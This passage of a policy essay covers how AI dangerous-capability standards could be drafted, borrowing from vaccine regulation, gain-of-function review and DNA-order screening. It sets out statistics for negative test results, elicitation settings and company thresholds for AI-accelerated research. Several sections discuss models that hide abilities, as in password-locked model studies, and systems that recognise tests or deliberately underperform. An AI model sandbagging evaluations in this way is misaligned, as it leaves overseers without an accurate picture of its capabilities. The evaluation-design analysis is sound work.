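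| Filled in late | The real strain and quality data on it | Current networks and tasks, tools and prompts for the newest models, alarm level |
| What starts the late part | A declared pandemic | A stated score on easier tasks |
| Checked afterwards | Side effects in the population | Real intrusions that a low score failed to predict |

Committees argue mostly about the items in the first row, such as what counts as an intrusion and what a developer owes the public. If the members settle these in advance, a small technical group can fill in the second row in weeks. The third row matters as much because the standard itself has to name the triggering event. The EMA's fast track starts when public authorities declare a pandemic, but no authority declares that an AI capability is about to arrive.

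The comparison is weakest when a new strain or set of tasks replaces the old one. Makers of seasonal flu vaccines change strains routinely, using the annual update procedure in EMA's *Guideline on influenza vaccines* (2025), so regulators have long experience of what a new strain changes and what it doesn't. A new set of hacking tasks, however, may change what the test measures. The committee can get some practice by replacing half its tasks every year while models still score in the middle of the range, and checking whether the same models rank in the same order on the old and new halves.

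The 2025 guideline also includes an emergency procedure for manufacturers who first apply during a pandemic. An AI standard needs a similar procedure for capabilities that its prepared parts don't cover, such as an interim rule that developers treat such a capability as over the threshold until a test exists.

### Rules about what an experiment might produce

American rules on research with dangerous pathogens have to cover organisms that do not exist when reviewers read the proposal, so they define the organisms by their effects. Under the official definitions, recorded in minutes from the US government's biosecurity advisory board (NSABB, 2022), a potential pandemic pathogen is one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. It counts as *enhanced* if it results from making a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease.

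*Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes a review policy that the Department of Health and Human Services set in 2017. The department's funding agencies had to refer any proposal "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced pathogen for an additional review of risks and benefits. The agency that wanted to fund the work thus decided whether the phrase applied, and the department's reviewers saw only the proposals it referred.

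The phrase does not give a probability. A reviewer who takes it to mean "more likely than not" would pass an experiment with a 10 per cent chance of producing such a pathogen, while one who takes it to mean "a real possibility" would refer it. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* reports that GAO's expert advisers found no clear standard for the phrase, and that the infectious-disease institute of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had referred only three projects in five years. U.S. Right to Know, which campaigns on the issue, takes this as a sign that the institute referred too few. That may be right, but the institute would also have referred only three if no other proposals had been dangerous. Outsiders could judge better if reviewers had written down a probability for every proposal they passed.

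A dispute over an NIH grant to the EcoHealth Alliance, a research nonprofit, shows what can go wrong even when a proposal is reviewed carefully. The NIH decided that planned work on bat coronaviruses fell outside the definition because nobody had shown that those viruses infected people. As a precaution, it required EcoHealth to report immediately if a virus grew ten times as much as expected. In a letter to Congress in October 2021, the NIH wrote that one altered virus had unexpectedly made mice sicker than the original did, and that EcoHealth had not reported this right away. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the results. The reporting requirement was a sensible addition to the forecast because it applied whatever anyone had expected, but it relied on the researchers to report against their own interest.

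A federal policy issued in May 2024 tried to clarify "reasonably anticipated" by defining it as what experts in the field would expect to happen with a non-trivial likelihood. The experts do not have to be confident that an outcome will happen, but outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely do not count. This rules out the "more likely than not" reading, though reviewers can still disagree about whether 2 per cent is trivial. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, the policy was to replace four earlier documents on 6 May 2025.

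The change of government in January 2025 made the policy's future uncertain, as the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* noted at the time. On 5 May, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order covers work that seeks or achieves certain harmful results. Intentions and results are easier to establish than expectations. But read literally, the order does not cover an experiment that is likely to produce a dangerous pathogen by accident, at least until it produces one.

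For AI, a rule of this kind would cover any training run that a developer could reasonably expect to produce a model above the threshold. It would apply before the model exists, when the developer can still improve its security cheaply. The committee could replace "reasonably expect" with a number. Before each large run, the developer would record the probability that the model will cross the threshold, and if that probability was 5 per cent or more, it would have to prepare the safeguards before starting the run.

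AI developers can test their forecasts more often than reviewers of pathogen research can. Suppose a developer gives each of twenty milestones on harmless benchmarks a 5 per cent chance, and its models reach five of them. If the forecasts were right and the milestones independent, that would happen only about once in 400 times, so the committee would have good reason to distrust the developer's 5 per cent forecasts for dangerous capabilities too. But the developer has the same conflict of interest as an agency reviewing its own grants, and Anthropic dropped its compute buffer because it could not make such predictions confidently. Tests during the training run can serve as a second trigger that does not depend on the forecast, provided the results go directly to someone outside the company.

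### Challenging the software that screens DNA orders

Some companies make DNA to order for laboratories. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz) calls this step a key choke point because it turns a digital design into physical material. Many companies use software to check whether an order resembles a known dangerous sequence. AI tools for designing proteins raised the possibility that someone could order DNA for a dangerous protein in a form the software would not recognise.

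The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, tested DNA companies' screening in 2023 while preparing for a workshop. He and two colleagues used AI to redesign the sequence of a known toxin and sent the results to four companies. Nearly all of the sequences passed the screening. A biosecurity official from the US National Security Council read their paper and advised them not to distribute it. The group instead worked privately with the makers of screening software and published two years later.

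Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) describe the larger test in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They used AI to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, entirely on computers, and ran them through four screening tools. Thousands of variants got through. After the developers updated their software, the team tested it again, and the tools caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec. The team did not publish the sequences openly, so researchers have to apply for them.

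The 97 per cent figure has limits. Nobody made the proteins, so the team ranked each variant's danger by computer prediction, and some variants it counted as dangerous may do nothing. The developers also improved their tools with this kind of variant in mind, and future design methods may produce different kinds. An average over a large set can also be too optimistic because a real attacker would not choose a variant at random. A harder problem, raised by one of the outside experts quoted by the Science Media Centre, is that screening looks for known proteins of concern, while a future protein could be dangerous without being a version of anything on the list.

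In 2024, ISO published an international standard for DNA synthesis, ISO 20688-2, that includes biosecurity screening. But a company can follow a rule to screen its orders and still use software that misses many dangerous sequences. NIST therefore prepared a test set of dangerous and harmless sequences, and several developers ran their tools on it without knowing which were which. The set needed harmless sequences because a tool that flagged every order would score 100 per cent on dangerous ones alone. The NIST comparison covered baseline screening, so it complements tests on the AI-redesigned variants. A tool should pass the baseline test before anyone relies on its results on the variants.

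A committee can challenge a capability test in the same way before any AI system has the capability. It could ask ten penetration testers to reach the marked file using methods the test's designers seem least likely to have considered. If three of them get an employee to hand over a password and the test cannot record that as a success, the committee has found a route the test misses. It should then repair the test and bring in ten different people, because retesting with the same ten would show only that it had fixed the faults they found. It should also include harmless cases, such as an administrator's program that copies files with permission, to see how often the test raises a false alarm.

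The screening team knew which answer the software should give because each of its variants came from a protein already known to be harmful. The committee can vary methods that human intruders have used, but it has no starting point for a method that no person has tried. A good result on a challenge set therefore supports a claim about variations on known attacks, and the standard should limit the claim to those.

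## Making a negative result mean something

A challenge set shows which known methods a test can detect, but regulators who read a report on a new AI system want to know how likely the system is to have the capability despite failing the test. A standard should give them what they need to estimate this likelihood, even if the estimate is a wide range.

### From a failed test to a probability

Suppose experts have seen how a system does on easier tasks and put the chance that it can carry out the intrusion at 30 per cent. The test's sensitivity is 80 per cent, so it detects 80 of every 100 capable systems. It also gives a false alarm for 2 of every 100 systems that lack the capability. (These numbers are invented.)

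Now imagine 1,000 systems like this one. Of the 300 that are capable, 60 fail the test. Of the 700 that are not, 686 fail. Capable systems therefore account for 60 of the 746 failures, or about 8 per cent. In general,

chance of capability after a failure = *p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

where *p* is the chance before the test, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate. The table keeps the false-alarm rate at 2 per cent and varies the other two.

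| Chance before the test | Sensitivity 95% | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 2% | 6% |
| 30% | 2% | 8% | 21% |
| 60% | 7% | 23% | 48% |

A committee that knows only that the sensitivity is between 40 and 95 per cent can tell the regulator that, after a negative result, the chance that the system has the capability is between 2 and 21 per cent. Raising the false-alarm rate from 2 to 10 per cent moves the middle figure only from 8 to 9 per cent. Existing systems provide plenty of evidence about the false-alarm rate but none about sensitivity, which matters more here.

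Experts will disagree about the probability, before the test, that the system has the capability. The report can omit that probability if it gives the test's sensitivity, because readers can then put their own estimate into the formula.

A second test helps if it misses different systems from the first. If two independent tests, each with a sensitivity of 80 per cent, both come back negative, the probability that the system has the capability falls from 30 per cent to just under 2. If both tests leave out the help desk, they miss the same systems and the probability stays near 8 per cent. Several tests can also miss a capability together if the system recognises a test or performs below its ability.

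To claim with 95 per cent confidence that a test's sensitivity is at least 80 per cent, the committee needs 14 positive controls, and the test has to detect all of them. If the test misses one, the committee needs 22 in total. Until an AI system has the capability, the controls have to be substitutes for such a system.

### Skilled people

People who do the work for a living are the easiest substitute to find, and we can learn about a test from how they score on it. *Virology Capabilities Test (VCT)* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 322 questions about solving problems with laboratory experiments, built with the help of dozens of virologists. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions from their own specialities, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, scored 43.8 per cent.

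If a committee had set the threshold at 50 per cent without first trying the questions on anyone, most working virologists would have fallen below it, and so would a model that knew as much as they did. Given the experts' scores, 25 per cent on this test is not evidence that a model lacks a virologist's knowledge.

The virologists may have scored low because the questions require knowledge that their job does not, or because the format, which gives credit only for identifying every correct statement, is too strict. To find out which, the testers would have to watch the same people solve real problems in a laboratory.

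People are also imperfect stand-ins for AI systems, because different things are hard for each. NIST AI 800-3, a statistical guide summarised in NIST's *New Report* (2026), analyses the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. On one of these, the science test GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard each question was for the models. NIST notes that the ratings may be wrong even for people. But if people and models do differ this much, a test that twenty penetration testers all pass may still miss many capable AI systems.

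### Models with a known ability

Researchers can get closer to a model with the real ability by training one to have a harmless version of it. For the intrusion test, they could invent an operating system that no company uses, train a model to break into it, and run the model on a copy of the network whose machines use that system. Since they taught the model the skill, a score of zero would expose a fault in the test.

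Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues used a related design in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They took language models of up to about 7 billion parameters that could do tasks such as programming and mathematics, and trained each to answer well only if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Without the password, the models seemed unable to do these tasks. The researchers then tried to restore the ability without the password by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further on examples.

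Fine-tuning on a few high-quality examples was often enough to restore the full ability. Fine-tuning on one kind of task often restored ability on other kinds too. Reinforcement learning also worked in many cases where the researchers had no examples and could only score the model's answers. The experiment gives a committee a reason to require fine-tuning, since testers who tried only ordinary prompts would have reported that these models lacked abilities they had.

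The weakness is that the researchers had hidden the ability themselves with a small amount of training, which a small amount of further training may be especially good at undoing. An ability that a model fails to show for some other reason could be harder to bring out. Good examples also have to come from someone who can already do the task, so testers can write them for a routine intrusion but not for an attack that no person knows how to carry out.

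Testing only a few models also limits what a committee can claim. If it built 20 such models and its test detected 18, the observed sensitivity would be 90 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the committee could claim only that the true sensitivity was at least 72 per cent, and only for models made in this way.

### Back-testing

Once AI systems acquire a capability, testers can run an older test for it and see whether the test detects it. This is called back-testing. The result comes too late for that capability, but it shows how well the method used to build the test works, which is useful for the next capability.

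An experiment with τ-bench, a customer-service test for AI agents, comes close to this. Princeton researchers describe it in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They studied 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task. They asked the agents how confident they were and compared the answers with the scores. Many agents looked overconfident. But some of the test's answer keys were wrong, so an agent could solve a task, be rightly confident, and still be marked wrong. When the researchers used only tasks whose grading they had verified, nearly every agent predicted its own success more accurately.

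Scoring errors like these are very hard to notice while every system fails, because a correct scoring program would also return zero. They become noticeable once systems can do the task, because the program keeps marking successful attempts as failures for no apparent reason.

The τ-bench study is limited as a back-test because it measured how well agents judge themselves and did not set out to calculate how many capable agents the test had missed. A back-test of a hacking test would have to start with systems that have shown the ability elsewhere, as Astra did when it broke out of a hardened browser. There will be few such systems, and if an old test detects three out of five, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent.

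Those systems are also likely to be much stronger than the first one that became dangerous. Some blood tests have a similar problem, detecting advanced disease reliably but early disease poorly. A test that detects Astra might have missed a barely capable system a year earlier, when a warning would have been most useful. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping old versions of their models, so that testers can find the first version with the ability and check whether the test detects it. Old tests are also more likely to be contaminated.

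### What to specify about elicitation

A sound test can still miss a capable system if the testers set the system up badly. Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) included tests of whether language models could exploit flaws in small programs, and the models did poorly. Two months later, Google's security team Project Zero published *Project Naptime* (2024), which used the same tests but gave models room to reason, a tool for browsing the code, a debugger, a way to run Python programs, and several independent attempts. The best score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on buffer overflows and from 0.24 to 0.76 on a group of harder memory flaws.

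The models were of the same generation, so most of the difference came from the setup. A regulator who had seen only the first result would have concluded that such models could hardly exploit a buffer overflow. The change combined new tools with more attempts, and the headline scores do not show how much each contributed, so a standard has to deal with each setting separately.

| Setting | What the standard should state | How a low score misleads if it does not |
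|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which programs the system may use, whether it has internet access, and how long testers may spend improving its tools | The system lacks a debugger that any attacker would have |
| Attempts | How many attempts it gets at each task, and whether it may keep notes between them | One failure may be bad luck |
| Computing budget | The largest amount testers may spend on an attempt, and when they may stop it early | The system runs out of budget halfway |
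| Fine-tuning | How many examples and how much training testers must try | An attacker who has the model's weights could add the missing step cheaply |
| Safeguards | Whether testers use a version without refusals | The system declines a task it could do |

The values set for a test, such as its budget, should come from the threat profile. If the attackers could spend $10,000 on an attempt, a test that stops at $100 leaves out most of what they could do. *Evidence for Inference Scaling in AI Cyber Tasks*, a British study of hacking tasks, found higher success rates with larger budgets. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science refers evaluators to this study.

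Testers often raise the budget until the score stops improving. This works badly when the score stays at zero, because a system that scores zero at $10, $100 and $1,000 may be unable to do the task at any budget, or it may need $2,000. Testers can instead find the best settings on easier tasks, where scores vary, and use them on the hard ones. This assumes that what helps with easy tasks also helps with hard ones.

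A standard needs to set a maximum amount of fine-tuning as well as a minimum, because with enough examples testers can teach a system an ability it did not have before. The resulting score is relevant if attackers could do the same training, as they can with a model whose weights anyone can download. If attackers can only use the model through a company's website that doesn't let them train it, a score after heavy fine-tuning would overstate the danger unless someone stole the weights.

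Testers should also confirm that they are testing the model they intended to test. The International Network warns that providers may serve the same model with different capabilities, for example after compressing it to save money, and that software faults can degrade a model without any obvious sign. It advises checking initial results against the developer's published scores. Testers need an easier test for this check, because a test on which every system scores zero can't distinguish a degraded copy from one that works properly.

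### What no successes can prove

Suppose the setup is right and the system fails every attempt. Its true success rate may still be above zero. A system that succeeds with probability *q* on each attempt fails *n* independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest success rate that the failures allow at 95 per cent confidence:

highest success rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

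If a system fails all 20 attempts at a task, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 14 per cent. With 50 straight failures the bound is about 6 per cent, and with 100 it is about 3 per cent. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so testers need about 300 failures and no successes to get it below 1 per cent.

What a negative result means depends on which tasks the model attempted. NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the questions in a test, from *generalised accuracy*, its expected performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalised accuracy are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions the test writers happened to choose. NIST points out that two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalised accuracy.

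In the intrusion test, 100 failures on a single copied network put an upper limit of 3 per cent on the system's success rate on that network, but they provide almost no evidence about other networks. If the testers make one attempt on each of 100 networks and all fail, the 3 per cent limit applies to all networks of that kind, provided the 100 are a fair sample. Five attempts on each of 20 networks provide more evidence about other networks than the first design and less than the second. In the worst case, the system always breaks into some networks and never into others. The 100 attempts then give no more information than 20 would, and the limit is 14 per cent.

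Good elicitation practice makes this harder. The International Network wants evaluators to tune prompts and settings on separate tasks from those used for the final result, and calls failing to do so one of the most common and serious mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using 2 to 5 tasks for exploration, 70 to 80 per cent of tasks for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent for the final evaluation. A committee with 40 networks might use 3, 29 and 8. If the system then gets one attempt at each of the last 8 and fails them all, its success rate on networks of this kind could still be 31 per cent.

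The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of each set usually matters more. For a negative result, the committee should reverse the proportions. It can tune on a modest number of easier networks and keep most of the hard ones for the final test.

### Attackers who keep trying

An attacker needs only one success. After 20 failures in 20 attempts, testers cannot exclude, at 95 per cent confidence, a success rate as high as 14 per cent. An attacker with that rate and 20 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Testers cannot exclude that same 95 per cent chance whenever they make only as many attempts as the attacker can make, even if all of theirs fail.

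To show with 95 per cent confidence that an attacker's overall chance is below 5 per cent, testers have to record about 58 times as many failures as the attacker has attempts. For an attacker with 100 attempts, that is about 5,800 failures. At an assumed $100 per attempt, the test would cost $580,000.

Measuring the parts of the task separately takes fewer attempts. Suppose a system gets into the network in 20 per cent of attempts, reaches the file in 10 per cent of those cases, and stays unnoticed in 25 per cent of those. Its success rate for the whole intrusion is then 0.5 per cent. Testers who made 100 complete attempts would see no success about 61 per cent of the time, even though an attacker with 100 attempts would have about a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But the testers could estimate the success rate for each part from a few dozen attempts by starting the system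 at that point in the network. The combined estimate is too low if the system has a route that skips a part.

How much an attacker gains from repetition depends on why the system fails. NIST AI 800-3 includes a statistical model that separates variation between questions from variation between tries at the same question. In its example, a group of models averaged roughly 83 per cent on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. Results for each logic question varied more from one try to the next, so someone who repeated a failed logic question would have a better chance of eventually getting a correct answer than someone who repeated a failed table question.

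Testers can look for the same pattern in an intrusion test by running the system against each network several times. If the system never succeeds, they will find no pattern, so they have to use easier networks, where it sometimes succeeds.

The number of attempts an attacker can make also depends on the consequences of failure. Someone searching for flaws in a downloaded copy of a program can fail a million times unnoticed, but an attack on a live hospital network may alert its security team on the second attempt. The threat profile should therefore give a number of attempts for each step, and the test report should use that number.

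### What the official guidance covers

NIST and the International Network have published voluntary guidance on several of these points. NIST's draft on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, was released on 30 January 2026. It recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). The draft also treats whether to allow internet access as an especially important choice, because a model that can go online may look up the answers.

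The draft is less demanding about repetition. It leaves evaluators to choose the number of trials per question by weighing cost against uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, because two models with the same average can fail in very different ways. The draft does note that high-stakes risk assessments may use best-case or worst-case behaviour instead of the average. For a dangerous capability, the relevant case is the system's best performance, which a single run can easily miss.

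NIST AI 800-3 adds the distinction between the two kinds of accuracy and methods for estimating each. It lets evaluators choose between them, provided they state their choice. Its more precise method, a generalised linear mixed model, estimates ability and difficulty much as item response theory does, and has the same problem with scores of zero. The guide is therefore most useful once systems have begun to succeed.

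The July guidance from the International Network has the most to offer on elicitation. Besides separate sets of tasks, it recommends that evaluators

- record every change they make to prompts and settings, including those they discard;
- report how much reasoning effort the model used, and set it to suit the purpose of the test;
- document whether safeguards were on or off, justify the choice, and describe any attempts to get round them;
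- run several trials of each task and report the uncertainty.

The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so it has no method for converting a score of zero into a probability that the system lacks the capability. It also excludes tests of AI agents, which use tools over many steps, so it does not cover the intrusion test, though it notes that many of its practices apply to agent tests. The guidance has no rules on fine-tuning. It recommends comparing models with people to show whether a score is good or bad, but does not tell evaluators to check, with people or by any other means, that the test can detect the capability.

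McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note that readers often cannot tell whether a low score reflects a model's limits or poor elicitation. Their proposed reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, addresses part of this problem. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society about what developers should disclose when they test models for chemical and biological dangers. The standard asks developers to report which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability, the exact version of the model, the safeguards in place, the elicitation methods, the number of runs, and what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong.

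The proposal deals only with reporting. A developer could follow it perfectly while describing a weak test, for example by stating that 0 out of 20 rules the capability out. A capability standard would have to go further and say when a developer may draw that conclusion. A clause for the intrusion test might read:

> A developer may report that it found no sign of the capability only if the system failed every attempt and the test detected either 14 of 14 positive controls or at least 21 of 22. The report must describe the controls and list the tools, attempts, computing budget, fine-tuning and safeguards used. It must give the highest success rate consistent with the failures at 95 per cent confidence. It must also give the chance that an attacker with that success rate would succeed at least once in the number of attempts given in the threat profile. If the developer does not meet these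 conditions, it must report the result as inconclusive.

Suppose a system fails all 50 attempts and the threat profile allows the attacker 10 attempts. The upper bound on the system's success rate is about 6 per cent per attempt, so the developer would have to report a 45 per cent chance that the attacker succeeds. Developers would object that this is a worst case, and that a system with no hacking ability would get the same figure. They would be right, but they could reduce the figure to 6 per cent by running 500 attempts instead of 50, if the system failed them all.

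## Worked example: a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

The drafting rules applied to the invented intrusion test can also be tried on a real capability that is close to arriving. AI systems already do much of the routine work of AI research, while people still direct it. A threshold for this capability matters because, as Anthropic points out, faster AI research could lead very quickly to all the other dangerous capabilities. Any warning margin measured in months would then be too short.

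### How much of the research AI already does

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had, by its own measurements, reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

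By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 workdays of AI agent work for every workday of human labour. The agents wrote code, monitored training runs and solved technical problems, but did very little high-level planning. People intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful attempts at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Kahn's article reported the first of these figures as "more than three days of research output" per human day. But OpenAI had measured running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea adds a full workday to the total.

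*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the results of one part of research, choosing and interpreting experiments. The researchers wrote eight tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model, and kept them unpublished. The AI system being tested decides which experiments to run, and a second AI system, the same one every time, writes the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, had at least two try each task under the same conditions, and used the best attempt as the baseline.

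The main score, the compute multiplier, is the computing time the expert needs to reach a result divided by the computing time the model needs to reach the same result. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

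A second score, which ignores computing time and compares only the final results, has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023 without accelerating. The two scores probably differ because results improve slowly towards the end of an attempt, so a model that finishes slightly ahead of the expert may have matched the expert's result many hours earlier.

TasteVal's tasks are also tidier than most research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, two models' multipliers fell by about half, although with so few tasks this could be chance. They checked 540 submissions and found none with a component that was new to the research literature. The experts' submissions had none either.

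An AI's ability to choose which problem to work on is harder to test. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research proposals that AI agents wrote from the literature up to 2025 with the work researchers published in 2026. The agents matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. However, this method counts a good idea as a miss if nobody published it. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark uses researchers' preferences between pairs of proposals as its answers, and other researchers agree with those answers only about 77 per cent of the time.

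Anthropic determined in November that it had met its threshold for this capability, as Zinner reported. A committee cannot infer from this whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind has met theirs, because the three companies' thresholds describe different things.

### What the companies wrote

| Threshold | Automation that counts | Speed-up that counts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (2025) | As if every researcher had a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Not stated | Its researchers in 2024 |
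| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | A "superhuman research-scientist agent" | Fivefold, "sustainably for several months" | Progress in 2024 |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | AI that could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Twofold | Progress without significant help from AI |

Either the automation or the speed-up is enough to meet the Critical and Anthropic thresholds. OpenAI's example of the speed-up is completing a step like the one from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks, which implies that the same step would have taken about 20 weeks in 2024.

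Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google DeepMind's levels cover models that could accelerate AI research "to potentially destabilizing levels". A tester would need a number to check whether a model could do that. The company applies its levels to large internal deployments as well as to public releases, which is sensible because a model can speed up research without being released. In April 2026 it added lower levels in some areas to spot less extreme risks sooner.

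### Progress or productivity

In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that the wording was unclear. Anthropic explained in April that it could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 of the policy says it means the first.

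Suppose AI makes 60 per cent of research work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. A 100-day project now takes 46 days, 40 for the unchanged part and 6 for the rest, so researchers work about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did its 60 per cent instantly, the project would still take 40 days, and researchers would work only 2.5 times as fast.

AI progress also depends on computing power. In an example from Anthropic, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). If computing power still grows only threefold, methods have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of research in one.

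If better methods arrive in proportion to the speed of research, researchers who work 2.2 times as fast raise total progress to (1 + 2.2)/2, or 1.6, times the normal rate. The same AI system is therefore ten times as fast on some tasks and more than doubles researchers' productivity, but falls well short of doubling progress. The 1.6 figure may be too high, because faster researchers may have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

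Anthropic revised the threshold again in July. Progress now has to be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. The second comparison guards against false alarms from advances like reasoning models, whose invention more than doubled the pace on Epoch AI's index.

The July changelog also covers a case where AI speeds up research but something else slows it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might continue. That is reasonable if the fear is runaway acceleration. But the company would by then depend on AI for much of its progress, a danger it addresses with a separate threshold for AI systems that could sabotage its work.

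After these revisions, Anthropic still wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It had also struggled with an earlier threshold, for AI that can fully automate entry-level research work. In February it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the earlier threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risks despite that decision.

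### Is OpenAI's threshold as bad as its critics think?

A May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that the Critical threshold comes too late, that nobody can measure it, and that OpenAI alone decides whether a model has crossed it.

According to the post, about three years' worth of progress would go by before the fivefold speed-up counted. That is roughly right if "several months" means six, since six months at five times the normal pace is 30 months of progress. The estimate assumes the pace jumps to fivefold overnight. If the pace climbed steadily from normal to fivefold over the previous six months, that would add 18 months of progress, for a total of four years of progress in one year. Six months at Anthropic's twofold pace would be only 12 months of progress.

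OpenAI could answer that "sustainably" allows it to act as soon as it expects the pace to last. It could also act on the other trigger, the superhuman research agent, but the framework does not define that term. The High threshold comes earlier but requires only stronger security. So the objection holds unless OpenAI interprets its own text generously.

The post cites an Epoch AI estimate that the efficiency of pretraining methods doubles every so many months, with the true figure somewhere between 4.5 and 14.3. This range is so wide that the estimate can hardly reveal a doubling of the pace, since doubling times of 9 months and 4.5 months both fall within it.

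The post's suggestion that even a fivefold speed-up might be hidden in this uncertainty is less convincing. A fivefold speed-up would cut the middle of the range from about 8 months to 1.6 months, far outside the range. If a later estimate were as precise as Epoch AI's, the two would have to differ by a factor of about 2.3 before anyone could be confident that the pace had changed. An estimate based on only a few months of progress would be less precise, so the difference would have to be larger. A lower threshold gives earlier warning but is harder to measure, so the uncertainty is a bigger problem for Anthropic's twofold threshold, the post's preferred option, than for OpenAI's fivefold one.

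OpenAI's wording has a worse gap because it does not name a measure of progress. TasteVal's compute multiplier shows improvement nearly five times as fast since December 2025 as before, while its measure of final results shows no change. Two honest assessors could choose different measures and reach opposite conclusions.

The complaint about self-certification is correct. According to the post, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluators in OpenAI's published tests of GPT-5.5. Under the framework, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has since called for outside auditors and government agencies to enforce such frameworks.

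The post proposes that OpenAI should halt when METR's 50 per cent time horizon passes two months (about 320 working hours), roughly the time a good researcher needs for a paper at a leading conference. The best models reached about 40 hours in November, so they would reach the threshold after three more doublings, or about 11 months. The rule is clear, and an outsider can apply it. But METR has few tasks near that length, and a model that completes them might still not speed up research much. The threshold would therefore work better as a warning than as a definition of AI that speeds up AI research.

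### Four ways to measure the speed-up

| Measure | How early it gives a signal | How easily a developer can game it | Whether an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on research tasks | First, possibly before staff use the system | With some effort, by training on similar tasks | Yes, with access to the system |
| Staff surveys | Early, once staff use the system | Easily, since staff know which answers would bring restrictions | Only by running the survey |
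| Share of work done by AI | As staff hand over more work | Easily, by changing what counts as work | Only with the company's records |
| Observed pace of progress | Last, after months of faster progress | With difficulty, mainly by hiding the best system | Yes for released systems, and for internal ones with access |

Surveys can mislead even when everyone answers honestly. In the earlier example, a researcher asked how much faster AI makes the work could truthfully answer "ten times" or "2.2 times", depending on whether they took the question to be about one task or a whole project. The committee should leave surveys out of the threshold, though they may show where work is getting stuck.

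The share of work that AI does is hard to interpret. Measured by running time, agents already do 3.1 of every 4.1 workdays at OpenAI, or 76 per cent, yet people still set the priorities and judge the results. OpenAI warns that as automation advances, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time and slow down the rest. A better measure would be how many ordinary research tasks AI finishes without help.

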